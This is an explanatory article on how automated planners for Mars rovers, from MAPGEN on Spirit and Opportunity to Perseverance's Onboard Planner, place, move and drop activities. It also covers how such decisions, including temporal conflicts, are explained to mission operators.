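# Explaining automated planner decisions to spacecraft mission operators

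## What does a planner decide for a spacecraft, and who has to understand it?

Robotic spacecraft carry out instructions that people write in advance. A Mars rover is too far away to steer in real time and can communicate with Earth only at certain times, so a team on the ground plans its work, usually one to three days at a time. Each task, such as photographing a rock, driving to a ridge, or sending pictures to an orbiter passing overhead, is called an activity. Software called a planner now chooses when many activities run, and sometimes which ones run at all.

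Specialists often distinguish planning, which decides what activities the team wants and under what conditions, from scheduling, which gives each activity an exact start time. Deliz, Connell and colleagues make this distinction in *COCPIT* for NASA's Perseverance rover, where people plan in a shared web tool, also called COCPIT, and a scheduling program picks the times. The scheduling program also adds heating and wake-up periods that nobody requested, so the distinction isn't strict in practice, and "planner" here refers to both kinds of software.

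People are still responsible for the plan. Someone has to approve it before it goes to a spacecraft that nobody can repair, and others will want to know why the drive starts so late or what happened to their observation. A person who chose the times could usually explain them, but when a program chooses them, the explanation has to come from another source.

Automated planning for Mars missions dates from 2004, when NASA brought the ground planner MAPGEN into the daily work of the rovers Spirit and Opportunity. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) describes what later missions used. The Phoenix lander of 2008 used a procedural scheduler. Curiosity, which landed in 2012, got an interface in which operators can enter constraints, though they do so only occasionally; engineers considered an onboard scheduler for it but left it out. Perseverance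 landed in February 2021 and has used a ground planner, Copilot, since its first sol (a Martian day, about 24 hours 40 minutes). Its Onboard Planner, flight software that shares Copilot's core algorithm, entered primary operations on 5 October 2023 (Parjan and Gaines, 2024, *In OBP We Trust*). By 25 September 2025 it had run 384 plans covering 656 sols (Chien, 2025, *Trusted AI on Mars*). The flight software, ground tools and procedures are together called the Simple Planner. Much of the public record on it consists of slides by the engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) who built it, so their assessments of its success are not independent.

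### One sol, from request to result

On a given sol, Perseverance might study some rocks from a distance, drive, and photograph its new surroundings. Mission teams outline that sol well before it begins. *Evolution of the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover's Strategic Planning Process* (Sun, Sholes and colleagues, 2024) describes four processes that run in parallel. Strategic planning decides which regions to explore, campaign planning sets routes and sample counts within a region, campaign implementation covers roughly the coming week, and tactical planning produces the next plan to send to the rover. The campaign implementation team keeps a look-ahead plan for three to five sols, and at the end of its shift it hands the next sol or sols of that plan to the tactical team.

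The tactical shift begins with the data the rover has sent back. On an ordinary day, scientists pick targets from the new images, engineers add their own requirements, and rover drivers work out a route. Mission staff call a sol "constrained" when the previous sol's data are insufficient to plan every kind of activity safely. Early in the mission, the team could not plan drives on constrained sols because it would not have known where the rover was.

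A rover usually has more to do than it can manage. On Spirit and Opportunity this was deliberate. Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues report in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN* that the mission encouraged scientists to ask for too much, because at that stage they had only rough figures for the rover's resources and nobody wanted to leave any unused. Some requests therefore had to be turned down. A person with the job title Tactical Activity Planner turned the requests into a plan. *My first day roving on Mars*, a first-hand account by a trainee in that job on Opportunity, describes sitting in on the morning science meeting and then working with the payload, thermal and mobility experts on what pictures to take and when, where to drive, and whether there was enough power.

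On Perseverance, the instrument and engineering teams edit one shared plan simultaneously, often for the first half of the shift. A lead then locks the plan so that nothing changes after the final review. Staff turn it into command sequences, check them against the flight rules that protect the rover, and send everything up as a single bundle. This has to happen quickly. Spirit and Opportunity's teams had 19.5 hours on the ground in each cycle, but Perseverance's tactical shift was averaging 6.5 hours in early 2025, according to Waldram (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*.

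The team sends commands to the rover once, in the Martian morning, and receives data several times through the day and night, according to SciTechDaily. The team designates one of these radio passes "decisional", meaning that its data should reach Earth before the next tactical shift starts. Pictures from the end of a drive usually need to arrive in that pass, because the team can't choose the next targets without them. Downlink engineers read the data to establish what the rover did, and the cycle starts again. According to NASA's account of the daily routine, a tactical documentarian records what the team decided and why, so that the next day's team can follow the reasoning.

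### What has to fit together

An activity has a duration, resource needs, and constraints that a valid plan must meet. Its duration can depend on choices that look unrelated to timing. For example, a scientist who asks for more frames or a higher resolution also makes the imaging activity longer.

A time window is a constraint on when an activity may run. Its ends can be clock times or events such as sunset. A dependency ties one activity to another. Deliz and colleagues illustrate both with the pictures taken after a drive. The pictures may be taken only once the drive has completed successfully, must come before the decisional pass, and might also have to end at least an hour before sunset because of the light. A dependency can involve the other activity's outcome as well as its end time, so a failed drive can remove the pictures from the sol even if there is plenty of time for them.

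Activities use shared and consumable resources. An activity holds a shared resource for a while, then releases it. For example, three of Perseverance's instruments sit on the same mast, so activities that need the mast pointed in different directions can't run at the same time. A consumable resource gets used up. Energy is the main one, and room for data is another. COCPIT's model sorts data into bins from 1, the most critical, to 100, and fills each radio pass from bin 1 upward until there is no room left.

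Energy and heat make a sol even harder to schedule. Reich and Chien (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars*, explain that Perseverance draws down its battery just by being awake, yet most activities need its main computer on. The rover therefore naps during the sol to recharge, and the planner has to decide when. Motors and instruments must also reach a safe temperature before use, so the planner adds a preheat before any activity that needs them and maintenance heating during it. Preheating takes longer and uses more energy at colder hours. Two activities that use the same heated zone can share the heat if they run close together.

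If a scientist asks to move an image from the afternoon to the early morning, the image itself takes as long as before, but the preheat gets longer, the rover may have to wake up specially, and a nap meant to save energy for the drive may get shorter. The same image needs very little extra time or energy if it comes right after another observation that uses the same hardware. Because the time and energy an activity needs depend on the activities around it, an accurate explanation of its place in the plan may have to mention activities that the person who requested it has never heard of.

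*Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022) describes how the rover's Onboard Planner considers activities one at a time in priority order. For each activity, the planner finds the intervals that satisfy the constraints, then checks whether the necessary heating and awake time also fit. If they do, it schedules the activity and does not move or delete it later in that run. This keeps the computation small enough for a processor that a modern phone outperforms by a factor of about fifty. It also means that a lower-priority activity can be left out because of where the planner placed an earlier one, even when a small shift would have made room for both.

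### Fixed times against a file of constraints

Until October 2023 Perseverance ran in the traditional way. One top-level command sequence, the master, started other sequences, the submasters, at exact times chosen on the ground, and each submaster ran the commands for a group of activities. Under the Simple Planner the rover receives a plan file instead, which lists activities and their constraints, and it works out the times itself. Connell, Reich and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software*, put the two side by side for a sol much like the one above:

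| | Master sequence | Plan file |
|---|---|---|
| Remote science | Starts 11:54:30, cleanup at 13:05:38 | Time range 11:30 to 13:30; about 53 minutes; needs mast and camera heating |
| Drive | Starts 13:12:34, cleanup at 15:10:21 | After remote science; needs mobility heating; not during a radio pass to an orbiter |
| Post-drive imaging | Starts 15:19:50, cleanup at 15:53:54 | After the drive; not alongside remote science |
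| Computer on and off | 11:42:03 and 15:59:12 | The Onboard Planner decides |

A cleanup is a short sequence that stops whatever is still running. The remote science slot in the left-hand column lasts 71 minutes, although the work is expected to take 53. Such padding is typical. An activity that ran over could prevent the next one, and everything that depended on it, from running, so operators set durations long enough for this to happen in fewer than one plan in a hundred. Gaines and colleagues cite a study of several Curiosity campaigns in which submasters finished on average more than 20 percent early, leaving the rover awake but idle, using energy until the next fixed start.

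With a plan file, the rover can use the slack when an activity finishes early. *Simple Planner on Mars2020 General Overview* (Moffi, Chien and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which the ground team allows ample time for preheating before a drive. The hardware warms up sooner than predicted, so the drive starts and ends early, and the science after it starts sooner. The rover can then sleep or run an "optional" activity, which the team marked as welcome if energy and time allow. The Onboard Planner reschedules when a plan starts, when the rover wakes, when an activity fails or ends much earlier or later than predicted, and on a timer. In flight, the scheduler has run about 16 times per sol, with as few as 5 runs and as many as 55.

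People decide how much freedom the planner gets. A time window can be hours wide, or so narrow that it allows only one start time for an activity, as the old fixed timeline did. When the windows are wide, the timeline that the team approves on the ground is a forecast of what the rover will do. The fixed timeline was wasteful, but anyone could look up when the drive was supposed to start. Before the rover began doing its own scheduling, Deliz and colleagues pointed out that the change would leave nobody able to step in between the final schedule and its execution.

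### Who asks, and what they want to know

The person who builds the plan has the most obvious need to know the reasons behind it. On Spirit and Opportunity, this person was the Tactical Activity Planner, who presented the plan at an approval meeting where scientists and mission specialists criticized it. Bresina and colleagues write that the Tactical Activity Planner had to be able to understand the plan, defend it and sign off on its validity. Saying that the software had put an activity there would not have been an adequate defense. On Perseverance, the Plan Integration Lead on Tactical (PILOT) has a comparable role and coordinates the plan with the leads for each instrument.

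Scientists have a narrower but often stronger interest, because they may not get what they asked for. When JPL introduced the Simple Planner, it told scientists that the planner could adjust the times of their activities, but that they still controlled the windows in which those activities could happen and what the activities contained. This assurance did not cover whether a given activity would run.

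The engineers who read the downlink also have to understand the planner's decisions. Under the master sequence, they could treat the approved plan as a good guide to what the rover had done and when. Connell and colleagues say that this no longer holds, because the onboard schedule can differ greatly from the ground schedule. For about the first six months, JPL staffed a temporary post, the Onboard Planner chair, to serve as the resident expert on the planner's behavior for both uplink and downlink.

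Mission operators do much of the explaining themselves, to each other. For *Soft Skills for Hard Missions*, Chan, Kim and colleagues (2026) observed five sols of Perseverance operations about two years into the mission, probably before the Onboard Planner took over. They recorded exchanges among roughly 45 people and coded 585 of them. The behaviors they identified included explaining how particular algorithms and ground tools work, pointing out the constraints on an activity, and passing on the motive behind a decision. About 19 percent of the coded behaviors served to fill gaps in colleagues' knowledge. The study was about teamwork and did not measure whether anyone understood the explanations, but it suggests that explanations from software would add to those operators already give each other.

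What operators ask about an activity mostly comes down to where it is, whether it has moved, and whether it is there at all.

An activity may be at a given point in the plan because of a time window or dependency that a colleague entered, or because the planner put it there to share a preheat or keep two activities from conflicting. An operator can safely challenge the planner's choice, but a colleague's constraint may protect the science or the rover.

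*Why did it move?* Answering this means comparing two versions of a plan, or a plan with what happened. An activity can move because someone on the ground edited another one, or because a drive on Mars finished early. One movie of dust devils was recorded two hours earlier than planned, at a better time for seeing them, which pleased the scientist concerned. The same change might have displeased someone who needed afternoon light.

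Operators seem to have the most trouble with the question of why an activity is missing from the plan. A dropped activity leaves nothing on the timeline to inspect, and the cause can lie in activities that the planner had already placed. Bresina and colleagues consider it especially important to explain why the planner could not insert an activity or move one past a limit. Gaines and colleagues cite a 2021 talk by Steve Chien, a JPL planning researcher, with the phrase "why didn't I get my observation?" in its title. By then the mission already had Crosscheck, a ground tool that shows Copilot's scheduling steps and why an activity failed to schedule.

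Operators can also ask the same question for different reasons. An operator with an hour left in the shift wants to repair the plan, and may only need to know that the image fits if its window opens twenty minutes earlier. To justify the plan to the scientist who lost the image, the operator needs a fuller account, including what took the time and why that had priority. An operator who wants to predict what the planner will do tomorrow needs something more general. Hazelrig and colleagues describe teaching operators to expect that, nine times out of ten, an activity will start as early as they have allowed, even where that wastes energy. This helps operators predict the planner's behavior, but it wouldn't explain the lost image to the scientist or help fix today's plan.

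These goals also differ in how easily anyone can tell whether an explanation has met them. If it helped with a repair, the activity now fits. If it justified the plan, the people at the meeting approve the plan or at least stop objecting. To tell whether it improved an operator's predictions, someone has to ask the operator for a prediction before the planner runs.

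## Why did MAPGEN's users rarely let it plan the whole day?

The operators who had to defend the daily plan for Spirit and Opportunity built it with MAPGEN, the Mixed-initiative Activity Plan Generator. In mixed-initiative planning, a person and a program take turns building and changing one plan. MAPGEN could also plan a whole sol by itself, but operators rarely used it this way, even though its developers thought the results were good.

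Operators evidently did not object to automated planning as such, since the mission relied on MAPGEN in other ways. NASA's Ames Research Center and JPL spent three years and $3.25 million developing it, and mission staff credited it with 20 to 40 percent more science, according to SpaceNews. The development team relayed that estimate, which covers everything MAPGEN did. The rover teams were still planning with it daily after the rovers had spent more than two years on Mars (Bresina and Morris, 2007, *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations*).

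### The parts of MAPGEN

The mission required MAPGEN's developers to use an existing JPL plan editor, APGEN, as the front end. APGEN shows activities on a timeline and stores a specific time for each one. It can simulate the plan to calculate its use of energy and other resources, and it flags broken rules. But APGEN can't represent a constraint between two activities, so it can't help fix them. The operator has to move an activity, recalculate and check again.

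The developers put EUROPA, a constraint engine from Ames, behind the editor. An earlier version had flown on the Deep Space 1 spacecraft in 1999. EUROPA treats the start and end of each activity as variables and the rules as constraints that link them. *MAPGEN Planner* (Ai-Chang, Bresina and colleagues, 2003) illustrates the difference between passive checking and enforcement with a picture that the rover must take between 10:10 and 10:30. With passive checking, the operator can put the picture at any time and finds out only afterwards if it breaks the constraint. When EUROPA enforces the constraint, the operator can drag the picture only as far as the edge of the interval.

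EUROPA's model included general constraints, such as the rule that a drive needs the rover's computer on. Other constraints applied only to a single sol. In *MAPGEN*, Ai-Chang, Bresina and colleagues give the example of a drive to a particular rock that has to finish before 13:30 local Mars time. APGEN offered no good way to enter such daily constraints, so the developers built a separate tool, the Constraint Editor, where operators could add, change and delete them.

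The hopper was a list of requests not yet in the plan. Operators could move activities from the plan back to the hopper, or give rough times to activities in the hopper and have MAPGEN complete the plan.

### How the planner works out legal times

EUROPA keeps the timing constraints in a simple temporal network. This is a set of time points, such as the start of a drive, joined by lower and upper bounds on the time between them. If t₁ and t₂ are two time points, a constraint has the form

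lower bound ≤ t₂ − t₁ ≤ upper bound

and either bound can be absent. A clock time fits the same form, because it is a distance from some fixed point such as the start of the sol.

Suppose an invented sol has three activities: a 30-minute photo, a two-hour drive, and 40 minutes of imaging at the new location. Nothing can start before 10:00 and everything must finish by 15:00. The photo comes before the drive. The imaging comes after the drive and must start within half an hour of its end. If p, d and m are the start times of the photo, drive and imaging, in minutes after 10:00, the constraints are:

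- p ≥ 0
- d − p ≥ 30
- 120 ≤ m − d ≤ 150
- m ≤ 260

The planner finds the earliest times by working forward. The photo can start at 10:00, so the drive can start at 10:30 and the imaging at 12:30. It finds the latest times by working backward from the 15:00 deadline. The imaging has to start by 14:20, so the drive has to start by 12:20 and the photo by 11:50.

Now an operator requires the drive to finish by 13:30. The drive must then start by 11:30, and the photo by 11:00. The new deadline also changes the latest start for the imaging to 14:00.

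| Activity | Duration | Range of start times | Range with the 13:30 deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 30 min | 10:00 to 11:50 | 10:00 to 11:00 |
| Drive | 2 h | 10:30 to 12:20 | 10:30 to 11:30 |
| Imaging | 40 min | 12:30 to 14:20 | 12:30 to 14:00 |

The imaging lost 20 minutes of its range even though nobody had changed it. A scientist who tried to move it to 14:10 would be blocked by a colleague's deadline for a different activity. This is easy to trace with three activities, but a real plan had many more.

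Once the planner has propagated the bounds, every start time left in a range belongs to at least one complete schedule that meets all the constraints. But the ranges depend on each other. The photo can start at 11:00 or the drive at 10:30, but not both on the same sol. So when the operator fixes one time, the planner has to propagate again before anyone fixes the next. If the constraints contradict each other, some activity ends up with no legal start time. The Bellman-Ford algorithm, a standard shortest-path method, does this checking quickly enough for a program to repeat it while someone edits the plan.

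A flexible plan keeps these ranges instead of fixed times, so it represents a set of possible schedules. MAPGEN displays one of them on the timeline.

Simple temporal networks can't express a choice. The rovers were not allowed to move the arm while driving, so a 45-minute arm calibration could go before or after the drive, but not during it. The network can represent either order, but not "one or the other", so the planner has to pick one and add it as a constraint. The developers call this planner ordering an expedient constraint. It then limits the plan just as a scientist's constraint does, although nobody on the team asked for it. Bresina and colleagues describe such decisions as arbitrary.

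### Moving an activity

Operators mostly changed a plan by dragging activities along the timeline. In what the developers called a constrained move, MAPGEN kept the activity within its legal range and then adjusted whatever depended on it. Suppose the photo is at 10:00, the drive at 10:30 and the imaging at 12:30, and the operator drags the imaging to 13:30. The drive is now too early, because the imaging has to start within half an hour of the drive's end. MAPGEN could move the drive to any start time from 11:00 to 11:30.

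MAPGEN would choose 11:00 and not move the photo. It kept a reference schedule, a running record of when each activity had been scheduled, and displayed the schedule in the family that differed from it least. It also used this record when it had to order two activities. The reference schedule did not have to satisfy the constraints, so operators could use it to sketch a plan with rough times.

A constrained move kept the planner's orderings in force. If the planner had put the arm calibration before the drive, dragging the calibration later pushed the drive later too, until some activity could move no further. To put the calibration after the drive, an operator needed a super-move, which lifted the planner's orderings during the move but kept the scientists' constraints in force.

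Even so, the automatic adjustments could unsettle people. Aghevli, Bachmann and colleagues (2006) write in *Planning Applications for Three Mars Missions with Ensemble* that it can be very disconcerting when activities jump around for no apparent reason, even if the jump corrects a violation. They drew on feedback from the rovers' operators and a 90-day study of how the operations worked. Keeping changes small means fewer surprises, but an operator still needs to know the reason for those that remain.

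### Three levels of automation

Operators could hand over the whole plan, a group of requests, or a single activity.

With "plan all", MAPGEN searched for a plan that included as much science as possible. With "plan selected goals", the operator chose some requests from the hopper, and MAPGEN tried to insert them into the existing plan without breaking any constraint. With "place selected goals", the operator picked one activity and an approximate time for it, and MAPGEN searched for a valid plan that put the activity as close to that time as possible.

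The search tried placements for activities and backed up when it reached a dead end. A complete search could have taken far too long, so the developers limited the effort spent on each activity according to its priority. When the search reached that limit, it rejected the activity and moved on. This kept MAPGEN responsive, but the search could reject an activity that a longer search would have fitted in, so operators could not assume that there was no room for a rejected activity.

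Bresina and colleagues report that plan-all worked well and came close to the largest possible number of science observations, but that operators rarely used it, for two reasons. Its plans tended to lack an intuitive structure, which made them hard to explain at the approval meeting. The plans could also often have been better on preferences and other measures of quality that nobody had encoded in the planner's model or priorities.

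Bresina and colleagues built MAPGEN and worked alongside its users, and they relied on their own judgment in describing how it was used. They give no usage counts or figures for how close the plans came to the optimum. They had little to gain from reporting that operators avoided the tool's most automated feature, so that finding is probably right, but their explanation for it is harder to check.

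### Hard to explain, or not good enough?

Early user tests, before the mission, also support the first reason. Operators found that a plan built entirely by the software was too hard to analyze, especially under time pressure. This was one of the developers' reasons for choosing a mixed-initiative design.

Instead of planning the whole day at once with plan-all, operators often used plan-selected to add a few requests at a time. Bresina and colleagues say that repeating this led to a result similar to plan-all's. Both methods used the same planner and model, with the same preferences missing, so if the final plans were similar, operators must have gained something from the process itself. The developers say that people found it more intuitive, partly because they could understand each intermediate plan as they built it.

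But operators could also fine-tune each intermediate plan, which supports the second reason. An operator who moves an image closer to noon between two steps adds a preference that isn't in the model, so the comparison can't fully separate the two reasons.

MAPGEN's users could set limits on a plan but couldn't express many of their preferences. A scientist could require three atmospheric images to be between thirty minutes and six hours apart, but couldn't ask for the widest possible spacing. Users could restrict a spectrometer reading to between 10:00 and 15:00, but couldn't specify that noon was best, so the planner treated 10:05 and 12:00 as equally good. Scientists also had views on which observations they would least mind losing together, and operators cared about the shape of the energy profile and how much work it would take to turn the plan into commands. The developers considered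 it infeasible to encode all of this.

The two reasons also overlap more than the developers' list suggests. Suppose plan-all puts the spectrometer reading at 10:05 and the scientist asks why. The true answer may be that the time was legal and the search happened to choose it. That explains the placement but gives operators no way to justify it. When the planner had no preference to go on, there was often no good reason for its choice. Better explanations would have made this clearer, but they wouldn't have made the plan easier to justify.

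Encoding more preferences would have given operators better answers, at least for some activities. After the rovers landed, the developers extended the Constraint Editor to accept preferences about start times, end times and the time between activities. Combining these preferences is difficult because a planner might maximize total satisfaction or protect whichever preference does worst, and the two rules can produce different plans. A scientist whose image moved to 10:05 because this helped four other people would at least have a reason, but would need to be told about those people and the rule. Optimizing also takes time, and MAPGEN had to remain responsive to its users, so Bresina, Khatib and McGann (2006), in *Mission Operations Planning with Preferences*, studied methods that don't search every possibility.

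So neither remedy alone would probably have been enough. The evidence is somewhat stronger that operators avoided plan-all because its results were hard to explain, since this difficulty showed up in testing and fits the way they chose to work. But some of what they found hard to explain was arbitrary, and only a better model could have fixed that.

McCurdy, Pyrzak and Vera, who also worked on rover operations, point to a cause that the developers' two reasons leave out. In *The design of efficient ground software tools* (2006), they argue that MAPGEN's technology was solid but was held back by neglect of interface design. They were presenting SPIFe, a successor with a new interface, so they had some interest in this diagnosis. Still, a clearer display would plausibly have made a computer-built plan easier to follow.

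MAPGEN also enforced its rules more strictly than the mission did. In *A Retrospective Snapshot of the Planning Processes in MER Operations* (2009), Barrett, Bass and colleagues, JPL staff looking back after five years on Mars, point out that a mission can formally waive a flight rule, for instance when analysis shows that it doesn't apply in that case. MAPGEN always kept its underlying plan consistent, but operators sometimes wanted to work temporarily with a plan that broke a rule. Aghevli and colleagues add that scientists negotiated over which observations to keep. They might trade time on one sol for more access to the rover on a later one, which a program that drops activities according to fixed priorities can't do.

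### Building a plan in small steps

Adding a few requests at a time gave operators some of what an explanation would have given them. They had seen the plan before each step and knew what they had just asked for. Since the reference schedule kept changes small, most of them were probably related to the latest request. By the time of the approval meeting, an operator could go through the plan in the order it was built. With plan-all, the operator received the whole plan at once and had to work out its structure afterwards. The stepwise method also gave operators a complete plan at almost any time, which is useful when a shift has a deadline.

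Nobody seems to have tested how well operators understood plans built in either way, so this explanation rests on the developers' observations and on what operators chose to do. An operator who builds a plan in steps can also remember when an activity went in without knowing why the planner put it on one side of the drive. If a request fails to go in, the earlier successful steps may not show what blocked it. Before landing, Ai-Chang and colleagues had listed explanations of planning failures among the features still to be added. After more than a year of operations, Bresina and colleagues called the need for better explanations the clearest lesson from their observations, even though operators had been building plans in steps the whole time.

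When operators plan in steps, early choices can block later ones. In the invented sol, suppose the drive must start by 11:30. The operator first asks for the 45-minute arm calibration, and the planner happens to put it before the drive. Then a scientist requests an hour-long arm measurement of a rock that the rover is about to leave. The arm can do only one job at a time, so the two jobs need 105 minutes before the drive. Only 90 minutes are available between 10:00 and 11:30, so the measurement doesn't fit.

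Yet the sol has room for both. The rover could measure the rock from 10:00 to 11:00, drive from 11:00 to 13:00, and calibrate the arm afterwards. If the planner had received both requests together, it could have found this plan. When the requests arrive separately, the planner keeps an ordering from the first request that made sense at the time. An operator who recognized the problem could use a super-move or send the calibration back to the hopper. But the obstacle is an arbitrary choice from an earlier step, so an operator is unlikely to look there first.

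Bresina and colleagues confirm that this happened in practice. When MAPGEN tried to insert an activity, it first enforced the activity's constraints, which often conflicted with orderings the planner had chosen before those constraints were applied. The number of observations the rovers lost this way is unknown. If the stepwise plans did end up similar to those made by plan-all, the losses may have been modest, perhaps because operators noticed and repaired the worst cases.

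Over the next few years, people took over even more of the plan's structure. At first, planning one sol's activities took up to four hours. Barrett and colleagues describe how staff began to sketch each sol as a "skeleton plan" in an Excel spreadsheet, often in less than 15 minutes, with blocks for activities such as remote science and communications. Scientists then chose observations to fit the blocks, and the constraints set in the Constraint Editor usually just made the activities in each block run one after another. By 2009 the staff could often plan up to three sols in under 45 minutes, and the MAPGEN step usually consisted of inspecting the plan.

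Operators' reluctance to let MAPGEN plan the whole day makes more sense if they wanted a plan whose structure they already knew, as well as one that fit in as many observations as possible. But months of experience had also shown the team which patterns kept recurring, and a spreadsheet was quicker for rough planning. Barrett and colleagues conclude that a tool's interface should be as simple as the task allows. The change to a spreadsheet shows that operators could do without plan-all, but it is weaker evidence of why they had avoided it.

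Even when people made the early choices, those choices still made some later changes harder. The chains of constraints made small changes easy, since shortening one activity let the others move earlier. But moving an observation to a different sol was difficult because it violated existing constraints. Staff had little time for such moves, so they rarely asked for them.

Aghevli and colleagues designed the next generation of tools, for the Phoenix lander and Curiosity, to leave people in charge of the timeline. The planner would list violations and try to explain their causes, but change nothing until the user selected "Fix Violations". It would then mark every activity it had moved, and the user could undo the changes. Users could also keep a plan that the software had flagged as invalid. Aghevli and colleagues expected this to help people build and repair plans they could understand and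 explain to colleagues, but in 2006, when the paper was written, that was still a design goal.

An adviser of this kind can help with a plan that already exists, but operators also wanted to compare it with plans they had not made. Bresina and colleagues list the sort of questions they thought a planner should be able to answer:

- What would have to come out of the plan, in order of priority, to give the arm instruments more time or let the rover drive further?
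- If a whole panorama doesn't fit, which parts of it do?
- What would the team have to remove or shorten to make room for another image?

These questions are about trade-offs, so operators couldn't answer them from the legal range of a single activity. They could remove something, run the planner again and see what happened, but each attempt used up part of the shift. The developers also wanted to show operators several meaningfully different plans so that they could see what kinds of choices they had. Operators also wanted some control over the search, so that they could tell the planner to leave the morning or a particular set of activities alone while it rearranged the rest.

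## How can a planner explain that an activity does not fit?

When MAPGEN could not insert an activity, it could already show operators why by listing a set of constraints that contradicted each other. But Bresina and colleagues report that only the developers read these lists while building or changing plans, and they did so to debug the software. The lists were accurate, but they could run to hundreds of constraints, and operators had no time to work through them.

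Two of the developers, Bresina and Morris, then tried to make the lists useful to operators. *Explanations and Recommendations for Temporal Inconsistencies* (2006) describes their method, which shortens the list, restates the conflict as a lack of room, and suggests how to make room. They built it into a standalone copy of MAPGEN with a simplified model of the rover, and took their examples from real planning problems on Spirit and Opportunity.

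### A conflict is a loop

A nogood is a set of constraints that cannot all hold together. It is minimal if removing any one of its constraints ends the conflict. In a simple temporal network, every minimal nogood is a loop of time points, which makes it much easier to explain than a conflict in other kinds of problem.

Take the invented sol in which work can start at 10:00, the drive must start by 11:30, and the planner has put a 45-minute arm calibration before the drive. A scientist now asks for an hour-long arm measurement and wants it done before the calibration. The constraints are:

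- The measurement starts at least 0 minutes after 10:00.
- The measurement ends at least 60 minutes after it starts.
- The calibration starts at least 0 minutes after the measurement ends.
- The calibration ends at least 45 minutes after it starts.
- The drive starts at least 0 minutes after the calibration ends.
- 10:00 comes at least −90 minutes after the drive starts.

The last line is an odd way to write that the drive must start within 90 minutes of 10:00. An upper bound in one direction is equivalent to a negative lower bound in the other, and writing it as a lower bound makes the constraints form a loop from 10:00 through the sol and back.

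The loop starts and ends at the same time point, so the time differences along it must add up to zero. But the lower bounds add up to 60 + 45 − 90 = 15 minutes, so no schedule can satisfy them all. The constraints in any loop conflict if their lower bounds add up to more than zero.

Textbooks usually state this with upper bounds, where a conflict is a loop with a negative sum. Bresina and Morris used lower bounds instead, which make the sum positive, because most of the constraints in these conflicts are more natural that way. The sum is then the amount of time the plan is short, which is 15 minutes in the invented sol. A program can find such a loop quickly, whereas extracting a nogood from constraint problems in general is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

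Removing any of the six constraints would end the conflict, but some are much easier to give up than others. The durations are more or less fixed. The scientist chose the order of the measurement and calibration, and a colleague may have had good reasons for the drive's deadline. Only the order of the calibration and the drive was the planner's arbitrary choice, and the operator can't tell that from a plain list of the constraints.

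### Shortening the list

An operator thinks of an observation as one activity, but MAPGEN divided it into smaller ones, such as moving the arm, switching on the instrument and collecting data. These parts determined the length of the whole observation, so if that length contributed to a conflict, the nogood included the constraints on every part. MAPGEN also applied many of its rules against overlaps to the parts, which added more links.

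Operators did find nogoods useful in the Constraint Editor, where they entered the scientists' constraints. Activities had no parts there, and the planner had not yet ordered anything, so the nogoods were short and contained only constraints that people had chosen. Operators had to resolve any contradictions among those constraints before they could start planning.

Bresina and Morris's method first labels each constraint by its source, which may be the planner, a scientist, the model's breakdown of an activity into parts, or a "pin" that an operator uses to fix something in time. The method then merges neighboring constraints with the same source. This typically makes nogoods from the mission's own model almost ten times shorter.

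Merging can also hide what an operator needs to see. In describing an earlier version, Bresina and colleagues warned that operators might find part of a shortened explanation mystifying, and proposed letting them expand that part on demand. They also found that a chain passing through several planner orderings could follow an almost random path through the plan. They considered replacing that part of the chain with one statement about where the planner had placed the activities at its two ends. The 2006 paper describes neither feature.

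### Seventeen hours of work in a twelve-hour window

In the paper's main example, an operator tried to add a reading with the alpha particle X-ray spectrometer on the rover's arm (APXS_1). The plan already contained another reading with that instrument (APXS_2), a reading with the arm's Mössbauer spectrometer (MB), and a radio pass to an orbiter (UHF). The scientists wanted APXS_1 first, then APXS_2, then MB. Switching on the Mössbauer spectrometer (MB_ON, a part of MB) couldn't overlap with the radio pass, and the planner had scheduled it before the pass.

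The original nogood had 49 constraints. In the simplified model it had 30, because the developers had removed detail that mattered only for writing commands later. Merging reduced these to nine:

| From | To | Lower bound (seconds) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Start of plan | 181,196,592 | Pin |
| Start of plan | Start of APXS_1 | 0 | Scientists |
| Start of APXS_1 | End of APXS_1 | 31,159 | Model |
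| End of APXS_1 | Start of APXS_2 | 0 | Scientists |
| Start of APXS_2 | End of APXS_2 | 29,440 | Model |
| End of APXS_2 | Start of MB | 0 | Scientists |
| Start of MB | End of MB_ON | 220 | Model |
| End of MB_ON | Start of radio pass | 420 | Planner |
| Start of radio pass | Origin | −181,241,466 | Pin |

The planner counts time from a fixed moment, the origin, which is why two of the numbers are so large. The 31,159 seconds for APXS_1 replace nine constraints. The rover needs 100 seconds to move the arm, 480 to switch on the instrument, 28,800 (eight hours) to collect data and 60 to switch off, and the activity ends 1,719 seconds after that. The other four constraints only put these steps in order.

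The two pins set the size of the window. The pass starts 181,241,466 − 181,196,592 = 44,874 seconds after the plan does, or about 12 hours 28 minutes. The work that has to come before it takes

31,159 + 29,440 + 220 + 420 = 61,239 seconds,

which is just over 17 hours. The plan is therefore short by 16,365 seconds, about 4 hours 33 minutes. Adding up the nine lower bounds in the table gives the same figure.

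### The "no room" explanation

Even nine constraints are a lot to read in the middle of a shift, so the method reduces them to two statements about spacing. Suppose an operator wants to put activity B between A and C. B's constraints determine how far apart A and C need to be, and the existing plan limits how far apart they can be. If they need to be farther apart than the plan allows, B doesn't fit.

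Bresina and Morris checked this explanation against sketches of six kinds of loop. It worked for all six, although the "room" could be a negative number. In some loops, B needs a gap before or after it. In another, B may start before A has finished. The chain can also run backward through an activity, for instance when a maximum duration causes the problem. Backward chains were rare on the mission, except where a constraint referred to a clock time.

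In the example, A is the start of the plan and C is APXS_2. The operator reads that APXS_2 would have to start at least 31,159 seconds into the plan, because APXS_1 can't start before the plan does and APXS_2 can't start until APXS_1 ends. But according to the second half of the message, APXS_2 can't start later than 14,794 seconds in, because the planner has put MB_ON before the radio pass, "together with science constraints or pins".

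The message doesn't show how the planner reached 14,794, but the operator could work backward from the pass:

44,874 − 420 − 220 − 29,440 = 14,794.

So APXS_2 would have to start no earlier than 8 hours 39 minutes into the plan and no later than 4 hours 7 minutes into it. These times are the same 16,365 seconds apart.

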